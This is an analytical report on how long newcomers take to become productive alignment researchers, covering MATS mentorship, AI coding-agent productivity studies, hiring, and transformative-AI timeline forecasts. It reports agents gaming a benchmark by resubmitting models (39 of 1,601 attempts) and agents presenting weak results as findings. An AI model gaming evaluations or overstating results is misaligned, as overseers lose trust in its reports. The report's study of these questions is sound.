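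MATS chose its cut-offs partly to fit the number of fellows it wanted, so a rejected mentor applicant may have been capable of supervising. Mentors do vary, though, and alumni in the 2024 survey got the least from those who had very little time for them or less mentoring experience.

In winter 2023–24, MATS also lacked the funds to admit as many fellows as its mentors wanted, though the same report quotes MATS's earlier view that mentor time was the limit.

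| Cohort | Mentors | Fellows | Fellows per mentor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winter 2023–24 | 23 | 63 | 2.7 |
| Winter 2024–25 | 38 | 77 | 2.0 |
| Summer 2025 | 57 | 98 | 1.7 |
| Summer 2026 | About 100 | About 120 | 1.2 |

The number of mentors has grown faster than the number of fellows, according to figures from MATS and its earlier reports. Some of the fall in the last column may be due to later cohorts counting co-mentors separately, but the fall doesn't point to a worsening shortage of mentors.

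MATS is also unusually attractive to mentors, and the rest of the field may be different. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* forecasts that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish research fellowships in 2026. At two fellows per mentor, they would need 1,000 to 1,250 mentors, or half as many if each mentored twice that year. The field had only about 500 technical researchers in early 2024. It has grown since, and some programmes use PhD students or other junior researchers as mentors, but finding that many experienced mentors must be difficult.

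A fellowship also takes much less of a mentor's time than a job or a PhD does. Three hours a week for ten weeks is 30 hours, while Gleave's minimum of an hour every other week comes to 130 hours over five years. A programme can therefore have plenty of mentors even if the field is short of people who can supervise researchers for years.

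## Do AI research tools shorten the lag?

AI agents probably shorten the time to a first piece of research, but nobody has measured by how much for people entering alignment. These agents are language models that write code, run it and fix the errors with little help. Most data on newcomers' outcomes come from people who trained before agents could do much of a project's coding. Agents speed up building experiments far more than choosing questions or judging results. They may also be taking over the tasks that newcomers used to learn from.

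### Code gets written faster than projects get finished

The largest studies of speed follow working software developers. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracked 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026 and counted their pull requests, which are sets of code changes submitted for colleagues to check. The monthly average rose from 21.2 before the order to 44.3 ten months after it.

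Other things changed at the company in those months, so He and colleagues also compared each developer with coworkers whose AI use had stayed the same. Their preferred estimate is a 46% gain. A stricter analysis, comparing developers only with people who hadn't yet started using AI, gives about 14%, though it tends to understate a gain that grows with use. Nobody randomised who used the tools, and the company put no limit on AI spending, so the result is better treated as an upper bound than as a typical gain.

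Ordinary engineers gained 27% and senior engineers 42%, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Even the ordinary engineers were paid professionals, so this is weak evidence about someone who is still learning to train a model. Developers gained 44% in code repositories created since 2022 and a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones, which is more encouraging for newcomers' research because their projects usually start from new code.

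*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and matched each AI user with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. Among people using the full range of tools, commits (saved batches of code changes) rose by 180%, but projects worked on rose by 50% and software releases by only 30%. Less active developers gained more, but they aren't necessarily novices, because experts who rarely post code also count as less active.

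Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gain with a model in which code and human effort are poor substitutes. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, where 0 would mean that neither can replace the other at all. A simplified version for one stage of a project, with equal weights on both inputs (an assumption), is

Y = (½ X⁻³ + ½ H⁻³)^(−1/3),

where X is the amount of code, H is the human work of checking and using it, and Y is what comes out. The exponent −3 follows from the elasticity, since 1 − 1/0.25 = −3. If X and H both start at 1, Y is 1. Doubling the code raises Y to 1.21, and unlimited code raises it only to 1.26.

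Building and evaluating took four of the roughly eight and a half months spent on the workshop paper in *The leaky AI safety pipeline*. If an agent had doubled the speed of that stage, the project would have taken about six and a half months. If it had done the stage instantly, the project would still have taken about four and a half.

Randomised evidence on experienced developers is less favourable. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, has developers work on real tasks from their own projects and randomly decides which ones they may use AI for. An earlier trial found that AI made them 19% slower. With tools from late 2025, METR (2026) estimates that tasks took 18% less time for developers from the first trial (95% interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less for new recruits (15% less to 9% more), but both intervals include no change. Dubach reports in *93% of developers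 use AI coding tools. Productivity hasn't moved* that between 30% and 50% of the developers held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. Those may be the tasks where AI helps most, so METR thinks the true gain could be much higher.

When people write code faster, reviewers also have more to check. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the number of pull requests per reviewer doubled, and the share that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. A mentor faces a similar problem when a fellow brings twice as many results each week. In the earlier calculation, a slow learner with three hours of supervision a week needed 23 weeks to make up for the mentor's time. If agents double the rate at which that learner's output grows, the figure drops to 11 weeks. If the mentor's hours double as well, it goes back to 23.

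### Choosing questions and judging results

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on research that has no score to improve. They gave an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the papers then reviewed the agent's results as if for the conference.

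The agents did all the engineering without help, but both papers failed clearly, scoring 2 and 1 out of 6 overall. The agents proposed ideas much like the original authors' but tested them on small or artificial datasets, then presented weak negative results as real findings. Both dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never changed course much afterward. When automated reviewers pointed out design flaws, the agents added caveats and carried on. They also left more than half of the model budget unspent.

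Two papers is a tiny sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. Another company's model, run on one of the questions, failed in nearly all the same ways, so the failures are less likely to be specific to one system. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test some of the newer models released since.

The agents' mistakes are close to those of novices, such as settling for a weak test or sticking with an idea that isn't working. A newcomer who relies on an agent therefore gets help with engineering but still needs a mentor. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which analyzed about 400,000 ordinary sessions with its coding agent, similarly found that people made most of the decisions about what to do, while the agent made most of the decisions about how to do it. Users who knew the subject well succeeded more often and recovered more easily from errors.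 Knowledge of the subject mattered more than coding skill, so agents may help a physicist working on a physics problem more than a web developer who is new to alignment.

Some of the information needed to choose a good research question isn't written down anywhere an AI agent could read it. In *MATS 9 retrospective and advice*, a fellow from the early 2026 cohort describes avoiding two dead ends because people in the programme knew that other groups were already working on the same ideas.

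Agents could still speed up the development of research judgement indirectly. If agents halved the time each idea takes, a researcher who now sees two or three ideas through in a year could finish four to six. This is the best argument that agents shorten the time to independence. It depends on the newcomer being able to tell a real result from a bug or a lucky run, since agents can also speed up learning the wrong lessons from false results.

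### Learning with an assistant

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested in a randomised trial whether AI help hinders learning. The work came out of Anthropic and its fellowship. They gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. None of the programmers had used it before. Half could ask a chatbot for help, including for the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz on the library without AI.

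The group with the chatbot scored 4.15 points lower on a 27-point test, a gap of about 15% (Shen and Tamkin report 17%). The gap was largest on questions about debugging. Average completion times did not differ significantly, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the chatbot. Forty-eight of the 52 participants had been coding for at least four years, so these were mostly experienced programmers who were new to one library.

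Participants in a 20-person pilot were a little closer to beginners, since several of those without the chatbot got stuck on ordinary Python syntax. The chatbot did save time in the pilot, but its users scored 1.7 standard deviations lower on the quiz, compared with 0.74 in the main trial. Though the size of that gap is unreliable with so few people, the result fits the common-sense worry that the less someone knows, the more time AI saves them and the less they learn.

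Quiz scores seemed to depend heavily on how participants used the chatbot. The seven who asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors averaged 65%. The four who had the chatbot write everything averaged 39% and finished less than three minutes sooner. These groups are small, and participants chose how to use the chatbot, so the four may simply have cared less about the library.

The trial used GPT-4o, now an old model, in a chat window, and participants took the quiz right after the tasks. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to harm learning more, because users can hand over a whole task without thinking about it. However, *Who is using AI to code?* (2026), an analysis of code from 160,000 developers, found signs that programmers who use AI move more readily into new areas of software. Newcomers to alignment are also moving into a new area, but the study measured what people produced, which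 can differ greatly from what they understood when they have an agent to help.

### Work that used to go to newcomers

Agents might also lengthen the lag by taking over the small tasks that newcomers start with. Willison (2026) quotes the machine-learning researcher Dimitris Papailiopoulos, who used to test a new idea by putting something together himself or asking a student for a quick run. He now gets a first answer from a coding agent and a few days of computing time. The student loses a small job that would have taught them something and helped a senior researcher.

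The Anthropic study *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) tested AI agents on ten kinds of misbehaviour in language models that existing benchmarks can measure, such as deception and giving in to a user's false beliefs. For each kind, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed training methods, tried each on a small model for about 30 minutes and shared their scores. Methods that damaged the model's general abilities didn't count. The best methods reduced all ten kinds of misbehaviour, including on a benchmark the agents had never seen.

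For comparison, Chen and colleagues paid 28 researchers to spend up to eight hours each proposing their own methods. All had worked in technical safety for at least a year (2.5 years on average) and had written a paper on one of the ten problems. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the problems. The agents beat the best human method on all seven, taking 6.4 hours on average. Each agent cost about $4 an hour in model use, while the researchers earned $150 an hour. Starting the agents off with the researchers' ideas didn't help, based on 30 runs with those ideas and 30 without.

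The comparison is unfair to the researchers, and Chen and colleagues don't treat it as a direct one. The researchers had one attempt and never saw a score, whereas the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, some of which would have scored high by luck. Chen and colleagues also caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same model to try to get a better score. The researchers also may not have been the strongest in the field.

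Even so, the result matters for newcomers. Improving a known benchmark with a new training method is a natural first project because it is well defined and easy for a mentor to check, but an agent can now do much of that work for a few dollars an hour. These agents succeeded and those in the Kirgis study failed largely because each problem here already had a numerical score. People chose the ten problems and checked that the benchmarks measured what they should. Chen did this work as an Anthropic fellow, so fellows can still be useful for choosing problems and checking benchmarks.

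Africa (2026), in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, argues that the field is now stuck on turning vague worries into precise questions. He thinks AI is rapidly automating technical execution, but that forming questions still needs human judgement and probably will until at least about September 2027. He wants the field to stop funding people for their ability to implement ideas. If funders agreed, newcomers would need research judgement to get the positions where they could develop it.

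### Junior hiring

In The Decoder's *Anthropic doesn't need junior engineers anymore thanks to AI*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark says the company is hiring more very experienced people because "the returns on intuition are much greater than before". The headline makes a stronger claim than he does. Anthropic has also hired many of its own fellows, so people new to safety can still get jobs there.

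AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026) counted 69 open jobs at eight AI safety organisations on 17 June 2026. About four of them (6%) were open to people early in their careers, while 46% had an explicitly senior title. Four jobs is very few for the 2,000 or more people expected to finish fellowships this year, although many vacancies are never advertised publicly and the eight organisations are a small part of the field.

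A count from a single day can't show that junior jobs have become rarer, let alone that AI is the reason. Safety organisations already complained that they had too few managers to supervise juniors before AI agents were useful. Agents could make that shortage worse, because busy managers could use them instead of supervising juniors.

### Which lags to change

| Earlier estimate | Likely change | Evidence |
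|---|---|---|
| 7–19 weeks of full-time study before a first serious project | Shorter to get through, not clearly shorter to learn | One small trial, mostly of experienced programmers |
| About 14 months from the application deadline to a MATS fellow's first publication | Somewhat shorter | Studies of professional developers, not researchers |
| About a year for an engineer to study and find a safety job | Longer, if anything | Employers' remarks and one day's vacancies |
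| 5.7 years for an American computer science PhD | None | No study of the effect |
| About five years to become a research lead | Unclear | Arguments in both directions |

Only the second row supports even a rough calculation. The 14 months include 4.4 months of waiting for the fellowship to start, which no agent can shorten. If half of the other 9.4 months (an invented share) went on building and running experiments, that work would take 4.7 months. Speeding it up by a factor of 1.14, 1.46 or 2, the range of gains at the software company, would save 0.6, 1.5 or 2.4 months and leave a total of about 11 to 13 months. Conference review and a mentor's time would take up some of the saving.

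Adjusting the 9.4-month median for AI tools may also count part of the gain twice. The fellows behind it started in June 2025 and January 2026, when coding agents were already in use, and many were still working on their projects well into 2026. The tracker doesn't record who used the agents. Older estimates need the adjustment more, especially the publication rates of fellows who finished before 2025. But a first paper written largely by an agent is weaker evidence that its author has become a productive researcher than first papers used to be.

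## Will newcomers be productive before transformative AI arrives?

Whether newcomers will be productive before transformative AI arrives depends mostly on whose forecast is right. Someone who starts in January 2027 and needs a year to become productive has about a 50% chance of doing so in time on the shortest forecasts, and about 97% on the longest. For someone who wants to finish a PhD first, the chance ranges from 1% to 80%. These figures come from a simple formula that assumes everyone becomes productive eventually, which is too optimistic. The formula also treats transformative AI as a single event, although forecasters define it quite differently.

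### What the forecasts predict

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) is the newest forecast and has one of the shortest timelines. All of its forecasters expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" (SAR) to arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows AI development. A company has an SAR when it would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. The forecasters also see a 35–65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, will arrive before 2028.

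Lifland and colleagues work at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose earlier updates focused on an easier milestone, the Automated Coder. A company reaches this milestone when it would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. In the group's August 2026 update, Brendan Halstead put the chance of an Automated Coder at 60% by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035.

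People inside AI companies give similar dates. Todd told Qureshi that Jack Clark of Anthropic sees a 60% chance that AI research and development will be automated by the end of 2028. According to Free Press Journal's *'All Humans Will Be Permanently Unemployable'*, Tao Lin, another Anthropic employee, expects AI to be at least as good as the best human expert in almost every field by about the end of 2027. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI set a target of building an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

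Broader groups expect a longer wait. In late July 2026, the median forecast on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, put the "first general AI system" in October 2032. Such a system must, among other things, pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test and assemble a complicated model car from written instructions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May. The median expert expects artificial general intelligence (AGI) in 2050, and superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting world events, expect it in 2047. Both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100.

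| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project (Halstead, August 2026) | AI coding is worth more to a company than all its human engineers | 60% by January 2030, 80% by January 2035 |
| Lifland and colleagues (November 2026) | AI researchers alone beat the best human team without AI | Likely in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues (November 2026) | AI beats top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
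| OpenAI (September 2026) | An automated AI researcher | Target of March 2028, with no probability |
| Clark (May 2026) | Automated AI research and development | 60% by the end of 2028 |
| Metaculus (July 2026) | First general AI system | Median of October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts (spring 2026) | AI beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median of 2050, if before 2100 |

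The 2050 date assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, a condition people often leave out when they quote it. The median panellist gave that an 80% chance, so the chance of AGI by 2050 is closer to 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%. Similarly, the AI Futures Project's forecasts assume that companies go as fast as they technically can. If governments or companies slow down, the dates will be later.

### How far to trust the shortest forecasts

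Lifland and colleagues changed their minds mainly because of a report by METR. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as in earlier years, though they wouldn't have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. They guessed that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the AI Futures Project's model had given less than a 4% chance of AI having such a large effect by November.

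Lifland and colleagues then projected the date of an SAR in several ways, and most of the results fell between February 2027 and mid-2028. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because several of the methods start from METR's estimate. Two others extrapolate Anthropic's own reports and give late 2027 and mid-2028, but Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that employees may overestimate how much AI helps them. They published quickly and warned that the modelling might contain errors, though they doubted these would change the conclusion.

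Outsiders can't check the most important data, because Anthropic redacted it. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) also describes OpenAI research that found progress sped up only slightly on a similar measure. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks overstate what AI can do in real work. He points to OpenAI's internal data, in which the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October than short-timeline forecasts imply. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz agrees with the direction of the update but puts the chance of an SAR in 2027 at slightly under 50%. He would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

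Forecasts of the longest timelines have a worse record, however. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of actual progress and found that superforecasters underestimated it most. AI experts underestimated it by less, and company leaders were a little too optimistic. Todd's rule is that what leaders promised in six months took between six and 18. OpenAI's target was 18 months away in September 2026, so the same ratio would put an automated researcher between March 2028 and March 2031. Eighteen months of evidence is limited support for a projection this long, but the rule seems a better guide than taking the target at face value.

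A median estimate of a few years therefore looks easier to defend than one year or 23 years. According to Mother Jones, even most people who work on AI safety expect extreme risks in a few years rather than a few months.

### Which event would end the value of a newcomer's work?

An Automated Coder wouldn't necessarily make new engineers useless. The definition compares a company that has AI coding but no human engineers with one that has human engineers but no AI coding, so a company could reach this milestone and still benefit from hiring another good engineer to work with its AI.

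The same is true of an SAR, despite its name. A company might prefer its AI researchers to the best human team and still do better with both. But a human researcher probably adds very little once a company has TED-AI, which is better than top experts at virtually everything. The gap between the two may be short. Mowshowitz expects a company with an SAR to use it to build better AI, and so to reach TED-AI quickly.

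AI is likely to affect research contributors earlier than research leads, because much of the contributors' value lies in programming. This weakens the case for a fast route, since an engineer could become useful within a year and AI could take over most of the job soon afterwards. People who choose the research questions stay useful until something closer to an SAR arrives.

Losing control of AI would also end the value of alignment research, whatever AI could do by then. Mowshowitz distinguishes the date when AI gains a given capability from the "Point of No Return", after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome. Lifland and colleagues think that companies aren't on track to align an SAR, so they think the two dates are close together. Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, sees a reasonable chance that within six months a disaster will kill very large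 numbers of people or someone will overthrow the government. Mother Jones calls the possibility of an overthrow that soon an outlier.

The other forecasts fit the question less well. The Metaculus event requires robotic skill, which alignment research doesn't, so AI could take over the research before the event occurs. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition requires AI to outdo strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, and AI could do so in research before it does in some others. If asked when human research would stop being useful, the panel would probably have given a date earlier than 2050.

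Some work would stay valuable even after one of these events. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) compares worlds in which AI research is fully automated by 2027, 2035 or 2045. In the later worlds, progress after automation is probably slower, which could leave a long period when people can use large numbers of controlled, human-level AI researchers. Someone who knows which problems matter could be very useful then. If automation comes by the end of 2027, there would be little time to use these AI researchers before superintelligence.

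### From a median date to a probability

Suppose the median forecast is m years away and the chance of arrival is the same every year. The probability that the AI hasn't arrived after t years then halves every m years:

S(t) = 2^(−t/m)

This curve has the same form as the one for unpublished entrants, with the arrival of transformative AI in place of a first publication. A newcomer who takes L years to become productive has a probability of 2^(−L/m) of doing so before transformative AI arrives.

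The expected number of productive years is the sum, over every moment after L, of the chance that the AI still hasn't arrived:

∫ from L to ∞ of 2^(−t/m) dt = (m / ln 2) × 2^(−L/m)

If m is 6 and L is 2, the probability is 2^(−1/3) = 79%. The average wait for the AI is 6 / ln 2 = 6 / 0.693 = 8.7 years, which is longer than the median because the wait could be very long. The expected productive time is 8.7 × 0.79 = 6.9 years.

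For an entrant in January 2027, the forecasts give four values of m, the median number of years until arrival. The middle of the range from Lifland and colleagues is an even chance of TED-AI before 2028, so m = 1. Clark gives a 60% chance of arrival by the end of 2028, which leaves a 40% chance of no arrival after two years, and solving 2^(−2/m) = 0.4 gives m = 1.5. The Metaculus forecast gives an m of about 6, and the Forecasting Research Institute's gives 23, ignoring the condition about 2100.

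The lags come from the earlier estimates for each route, adjusted for the calendar:

- One year is what an engineer might need to study and find a safety job. It is slightly too short for a fellow's first paper. An entrant in January 2027 has missed the deadline for the winter MATS cohort. If the summer cohort starts in mid-June, as it did in 2025, its median fellow would publish in late March 2028, after about 15 months. That is the month of OpenAI's target.
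- Two years is a little more than the median for someone who gets into MATS on a second attempt.
- Six years is the low end of the estimate for becoming an independent researcher.
- A PhD would take about 7.4 years, because the entrant has just missed the December deadline and would start in September 2028.

Each cell shows the chance of being productive before the AI arrives, with the expected productive years in brackets.

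| Median arrival of the AI | Lag of 1 year | 2 years | 6 years | 7.4 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year away | 50% (0.7) | 25% (0.4) | 2% (under 0.1) | 1% (under 0.1) |
| 1.5 years away | 63% (1.4) | 40% (0.9) | 6% (0.1) | 3% (0.1) |
| 6 years away | 89% (7.7) | 79% (6.9) | 50% (4.3) | 43% (3.7) |
| 23 years away | 97% (32.2) | 94% (31.2) | 83% (27.7) | 80% (26.5) |

The choice of forecast matters much more for slow routes. With a one-year lag, the chance of becoming productive before transformative AI arrives is about half as high under the shortest forecast as under the longest. With a six-year lag, it is 2% under the shortest and 83% under the longest. The expected years in the bottom row exceed many people's remaining careers, so they aren't useful to a 50-year-old.

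The last column is too pessimistic about PhD students, because they do research before they graduate. Lawsen (2023), in *Whether you should do a PhD doesn’t depend much on timelines*, suggests thinking of a PhD as closer to an entry-level research job than to more school, though students on American programmes often take classes for the first year or two. If the January 2027 entrant's first project is about alignment and takes eight to 12 months, their first alignment paper would come 2.3 to 2.7 years after the decision, which is closest to the two-year column.

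### A median is not a deadline

For a student who will finish a PhD in 7.4 years, the formula gives a 43% chance of finishing in time and an average of 3.7 productive years, even though the Metaculus median is only six years away. This is because half of the probability lies after the median, some of it long after. The common shortcut of subtracting the lag from the median date ignores this spread and gives −1.4 years, which suggests that the student will be too late.

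Lawsen, then an adviser at 80,000 Hours, used a Metaculus forecast for AGI to warn against assuming that work begun after the median date would be worthless. The median was July 2027, about four and a half years away, but the forecasters put a 41% chance on AGI arriving after January 2029, six years from when he was writing. They also gave a 9% chance that it had already arrived, so he divided 41 by the remaining 91 and got 45%. Even if all work after AGI were worthless, a career that started six years late would keep 45% of its value, assuming each year's work is equally valuable.

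Subtracting the lag from the median time until transformative AI can also make a fast route look too safe. If the median is six years and a newcomer takes one year to become productive, subtraction gives five productive years. This leaves out an 11% chance of having none. The average is 7.7 productive years, because the AI might arrive much later than 2033.

People also mistake the most likely year for the median. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described a detailed scenario in which AI becomes superhuman in 2027. They later added a note explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later.

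Median forecasts also change a lot. According to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months. Eli Lifland's median for an SAR moved from about 2030 to 2027 after the METR report. A PhD student could see several changes of this size before finishing. Mowshowitz argues that a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows, or if it fails when the crucial events come later.

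### What the formula leaves out

Variation in lags slightly raises the chance that a newcomer becomes productive before transformative AI arrives. If the median arrival is one year away, someone who is certain to need two years has a 25% chance. Someone equally likely to need one year or three has a 31% chance, the average of 50% and 12.5%. This is higher because needing a year less adds 25 percentage points, while needing a year more subtracts only 12.5.

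Allowing for people who never become productive makes a bigger difference. If 60% of students complete their PhDs, which is towards the top of the range found for computing programmes, then using the Metaculus median, the chance of earning the degree before transformative AI arrives falls from 43% to 26%, and the expected productive years after the degree fall from 3.7 to 2.2. These figures apply only to people who need the degree, because a student who leaves for a safety job may still do useful work.

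The MATS data allow a fuller correction for fellows, one that accounts for both the variation in how long they take to publish and those who never publish. The table assumes that a cohort starts in mid-June 2027 and publishes at the pace of earlier ones, that each group of fellows publishes at the midpoint of its period, and that the median arrival date for transformative AI is 1.5 years away.

| When fellows publish | Share of fellows | Months after January 2027 | Chance the AI hasn't arrived | Share who publish first |
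|---|---|---|---|---|
| By month 4 of the fellowship | 14% | 7.5 | 75% | 10% |
| Months 4 to 11 | 45% | 13 | 61% | 27% |
| Months 11 to 16 | 14% | 19 | 48% | 7% |
| No recorded publication | 27% | – | – | 0% |
| All fellows | 100% | | | 44% |

Using only the median lag of about 15 months would have given 56% instead of 44%. The whole difference comes from the 27% without a publication. The table covers only people who got a place, so 44% isn't the chance for everyone who applies.

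The yearly chance of arrival probably won't stay the same either. If no Automated Coder exists in January 2027, Halstead's August forecast implies about a 26% chance of one arriving each year until 2030, then about 13% a year until 2035. Someone who needs six years to become independent would have a 26% chance of doing so before an Automated Coder arrives, compared with 16% if the yearly chance of arrival stayed at its early level. Computing power and the number of human researchers will probably grow more slowly in later years, according to a reply under an AI Futures Project post, so any delay could be long.

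Disagreement between forecasters has the same effect. Suppose a newcomer gives equal weight to forecasts with medians of one, six and 23 years. These weights are invented, and the forecasts are of different events. The chance that transformative AI arrives is then 21% in the first year but only 6.5% in the seventh if it hasn't arrived by then, because each year without it makes the shortest forecast less plausible. A newcomer who takes six years to become productive has a 45% chance of doing so before it arrives. Averaging the three medians instead gives a median of ten years and a 66% chance, which is much too optimistic.

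In the very near term, the yearly chance could rise instead. A forecast that puts an SAR in the second half of 2027 implies a low chance of one in January and a much higher chance by autumn. In that case, the constant-chance formula is too pessimistic for someone who can contribute within a few months.

The formula also counts every productive year equally. A commenter on Lawsen's post argues that earlier work is worth more because the field is growing and some research has to happen in sequence, so 100 people working for one year achieve far less than ten people working for ten. The commenter thinks that doing a year of work one year earlier could make it 10–20% more valuable. At 15%, work done five years later is worth about half as much (1.15⁵ = 2.0). With a median of six years until transformative AI, a person with a six-year lag has 56% of the expected productive years of someone with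 a one-year lag, but only 28% of the expected value.

Lawsen accepts that this matters but thinks other effects work against it. People who do their research just before AGI will have a much better idea of what it looks like, and experienced leads may become more useful as the field fills with juniors who need direction. He also thinks a PhD mostly removes a person's least experienced years of work rather than delaying all of them. If that is right, the delay loses less value than the 28% figure implies, and how much less depends on how much better the later research is.

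## When is a slower route worth the delay?

A slower route into alignment research is worth the delay if it improves a person's later work enough to make up for the lost years. If the median arrival date for transformative AI is six years away, a route that takes five extra years has to make each later year of research about 1.8 times as valuable. The figure falls to 1.2 if the median is 23 years away and rises to 10 if it is 18 months away. Nobody seems to have measured how much a PhD improves someone's research, so people argue about it. They also argue about whether early work is worth more than late work.

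### The break-even ratio

With a constant yearly chance of arrival and a median of m years, a newcomer with a lag of L years can expect (m / ln 2) × 2^(−L/m) productive years. Suppose the fast route takes L₁ years, the slow one takes L₂, and each year of work after the slow route is worth q times as much. The two routes are equally good when

q × 2^(−L₂/m) = 2^(−L₁/m), which gives q = 2^((L₂ − L₁)/m).

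The requirement depends only on the extra delay, so it is the same for someone choosing between one year and six as for someone choosing between three and eight. It doubles with every further m years of delay.

A simpler method is to assume that the AI arrives in exactly T years. The slow route then has to be (T − L₁)/(T − L₂) times as good as the fast one. The table compares the two methods for lags of one and six years.

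| Years until arrival (median or fixed date) | Required ratio, constant yearly chance | Required ratio, fixed date |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 10 | Never worth it |
| 6 | 1.8 | Never worth it |
| 10 | 1.4 | 2.3 |
| 23 | 1.2 | 1.3 |

The fixed-date method requires a larger gain to justify a delay because it ignores the chance that transformative AI arrives late. Gleave and colleagues reason this way. They call the research-lead path unattractive if transformative AI is less than five years away, but much stronger if it is ten years away, which leaves about five years to work as a lead. A commenter objected that "within 10 years" could mean nine years or one, and concluded that people should start research as soon as possible.

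The commenter is right about the uncertainty, but it favours the slow route here. If the AI will certainly arrive in ten years, five years of preparation use up half of the available time. If ten years is only the median, they use up 29% of the expected productive years, because the possible long waits outweigh the early arrivals. Retirement reduces this advantage a little by limiting how much of a long wait a researcher can use. With a 23-year median, the slow route must make someone who will stop working in 40 years 1.25 times as productive to break even, instead of 1.16 times.

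### What happens during the extra years

The basic ratio assumes that people on the slow route produce nothing until they finish, which is wrong for PhD students. Lawsen gives the examples of Alex Turner's thesis and a paper that Collin Burns wrote by the second year of his PhD. If a student's research during the extra years is worth a fraction u of what they would have done on the fast route, the requirement becomes

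q = u + (1 − u) × 2^((L₂ − L₁)/m).

When u is one half, the requirement for five extra years falls from 1.8 to 1.4 at a six-year median, and from 10 to 5.5 at 18 months. When u is 1, there is no loss from the delay.

PhD students also have to wait for the programme to start. The January 2027 entrant who takes 7.4 years to finish a PhD might start producing useful alignment research about 2.5 years after deciding. If that work is worth half as much as an early hire's, it lowers the requirement at a six-year median from 2.1 to 1.7 but doesn't remove it.

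People on the fast route also get better at their jobs, so a student's improvement during a PhD has to be compared with theirs. Suppose a newcomer who skips the PhD doubles their output after five years of work. At a six-year median, the PhD graduate then has to produce 2.8 times the newcomer's starting output to match the doubled output and make up for the lost years. In the PhD's favour, Lawsen points out that people on the other path often spend their first couple of years learning the basics too.

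### Could a PhD triple the quality of someone's research?

Another commenter under Gleave's post replied to the objection about uncertain dates by suggesting that a PhD might make someone's research three times as good. They thought this plausible because research is "heavy-tailed", meaning that a few people or projects account for much of the value. If they are right, a five-year delay is worthwhile whenever the median date is more than about 3.2 years away.

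Heavy tails make threefold gaps between researchers common, but that doesn't mean training causes them. Suppose researchers' output is lognormal, meaning its logarithm follows a bell curve. If that curve has a standard deviation of 2, tripling a median researcher's output moves them to the 71st percentile, which sounds achievable. If the standard deviation is 1, they have to reach the 86th percentile, and if it is 0.5, the 99th. There seems to be no estimate of this standard deviation for alignment researchers.

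There is some support for the view that a PhD has a large effect on the type of job a person gets. 80,000 Hours says that someone who could get into a top-10 machine-learning PhD would be on track to become a research lead. In *AI safety technical research career review*, a forum copy of its guide, it adds that lead roles are probably higher-impact generally. A PhD could therefore make a person more valuable by changing their job, even if it only modestly improves their technical work.

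Commenters with direct experience of academia disagree about the training itself. One said that PhDs teach students to run baselines, repeat experiments with different random seeds and report confidence intervals, which untrained safety researchers often fail to do. These habits matter, but a good mentor could probably teach them in a few months. The same commenter conceded that admissions might explain much of why PhD students turn out well. Another, with a PhD in cognitive psychology, guessed that students usually spend less than 1% of their time developing and evaluating research programmes, which is under three weeks over five years. A third warned that many advisers teach bad methods, in which case the ratio could be below 1.

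A fair test would compare people who narrowly got into PhD programmes with people who narrowly missed, and have reviewers rate their later research without knowing who was in which group. If the standard deviation is 1, as in the second case above, 13 people in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting a tripling. Detecting a ratio of 1.8 would take about 45 in each group, and a ratio of 1.2 about 470. Real studies would need more, because some people who get in leave early and some who miss out get in the next year.

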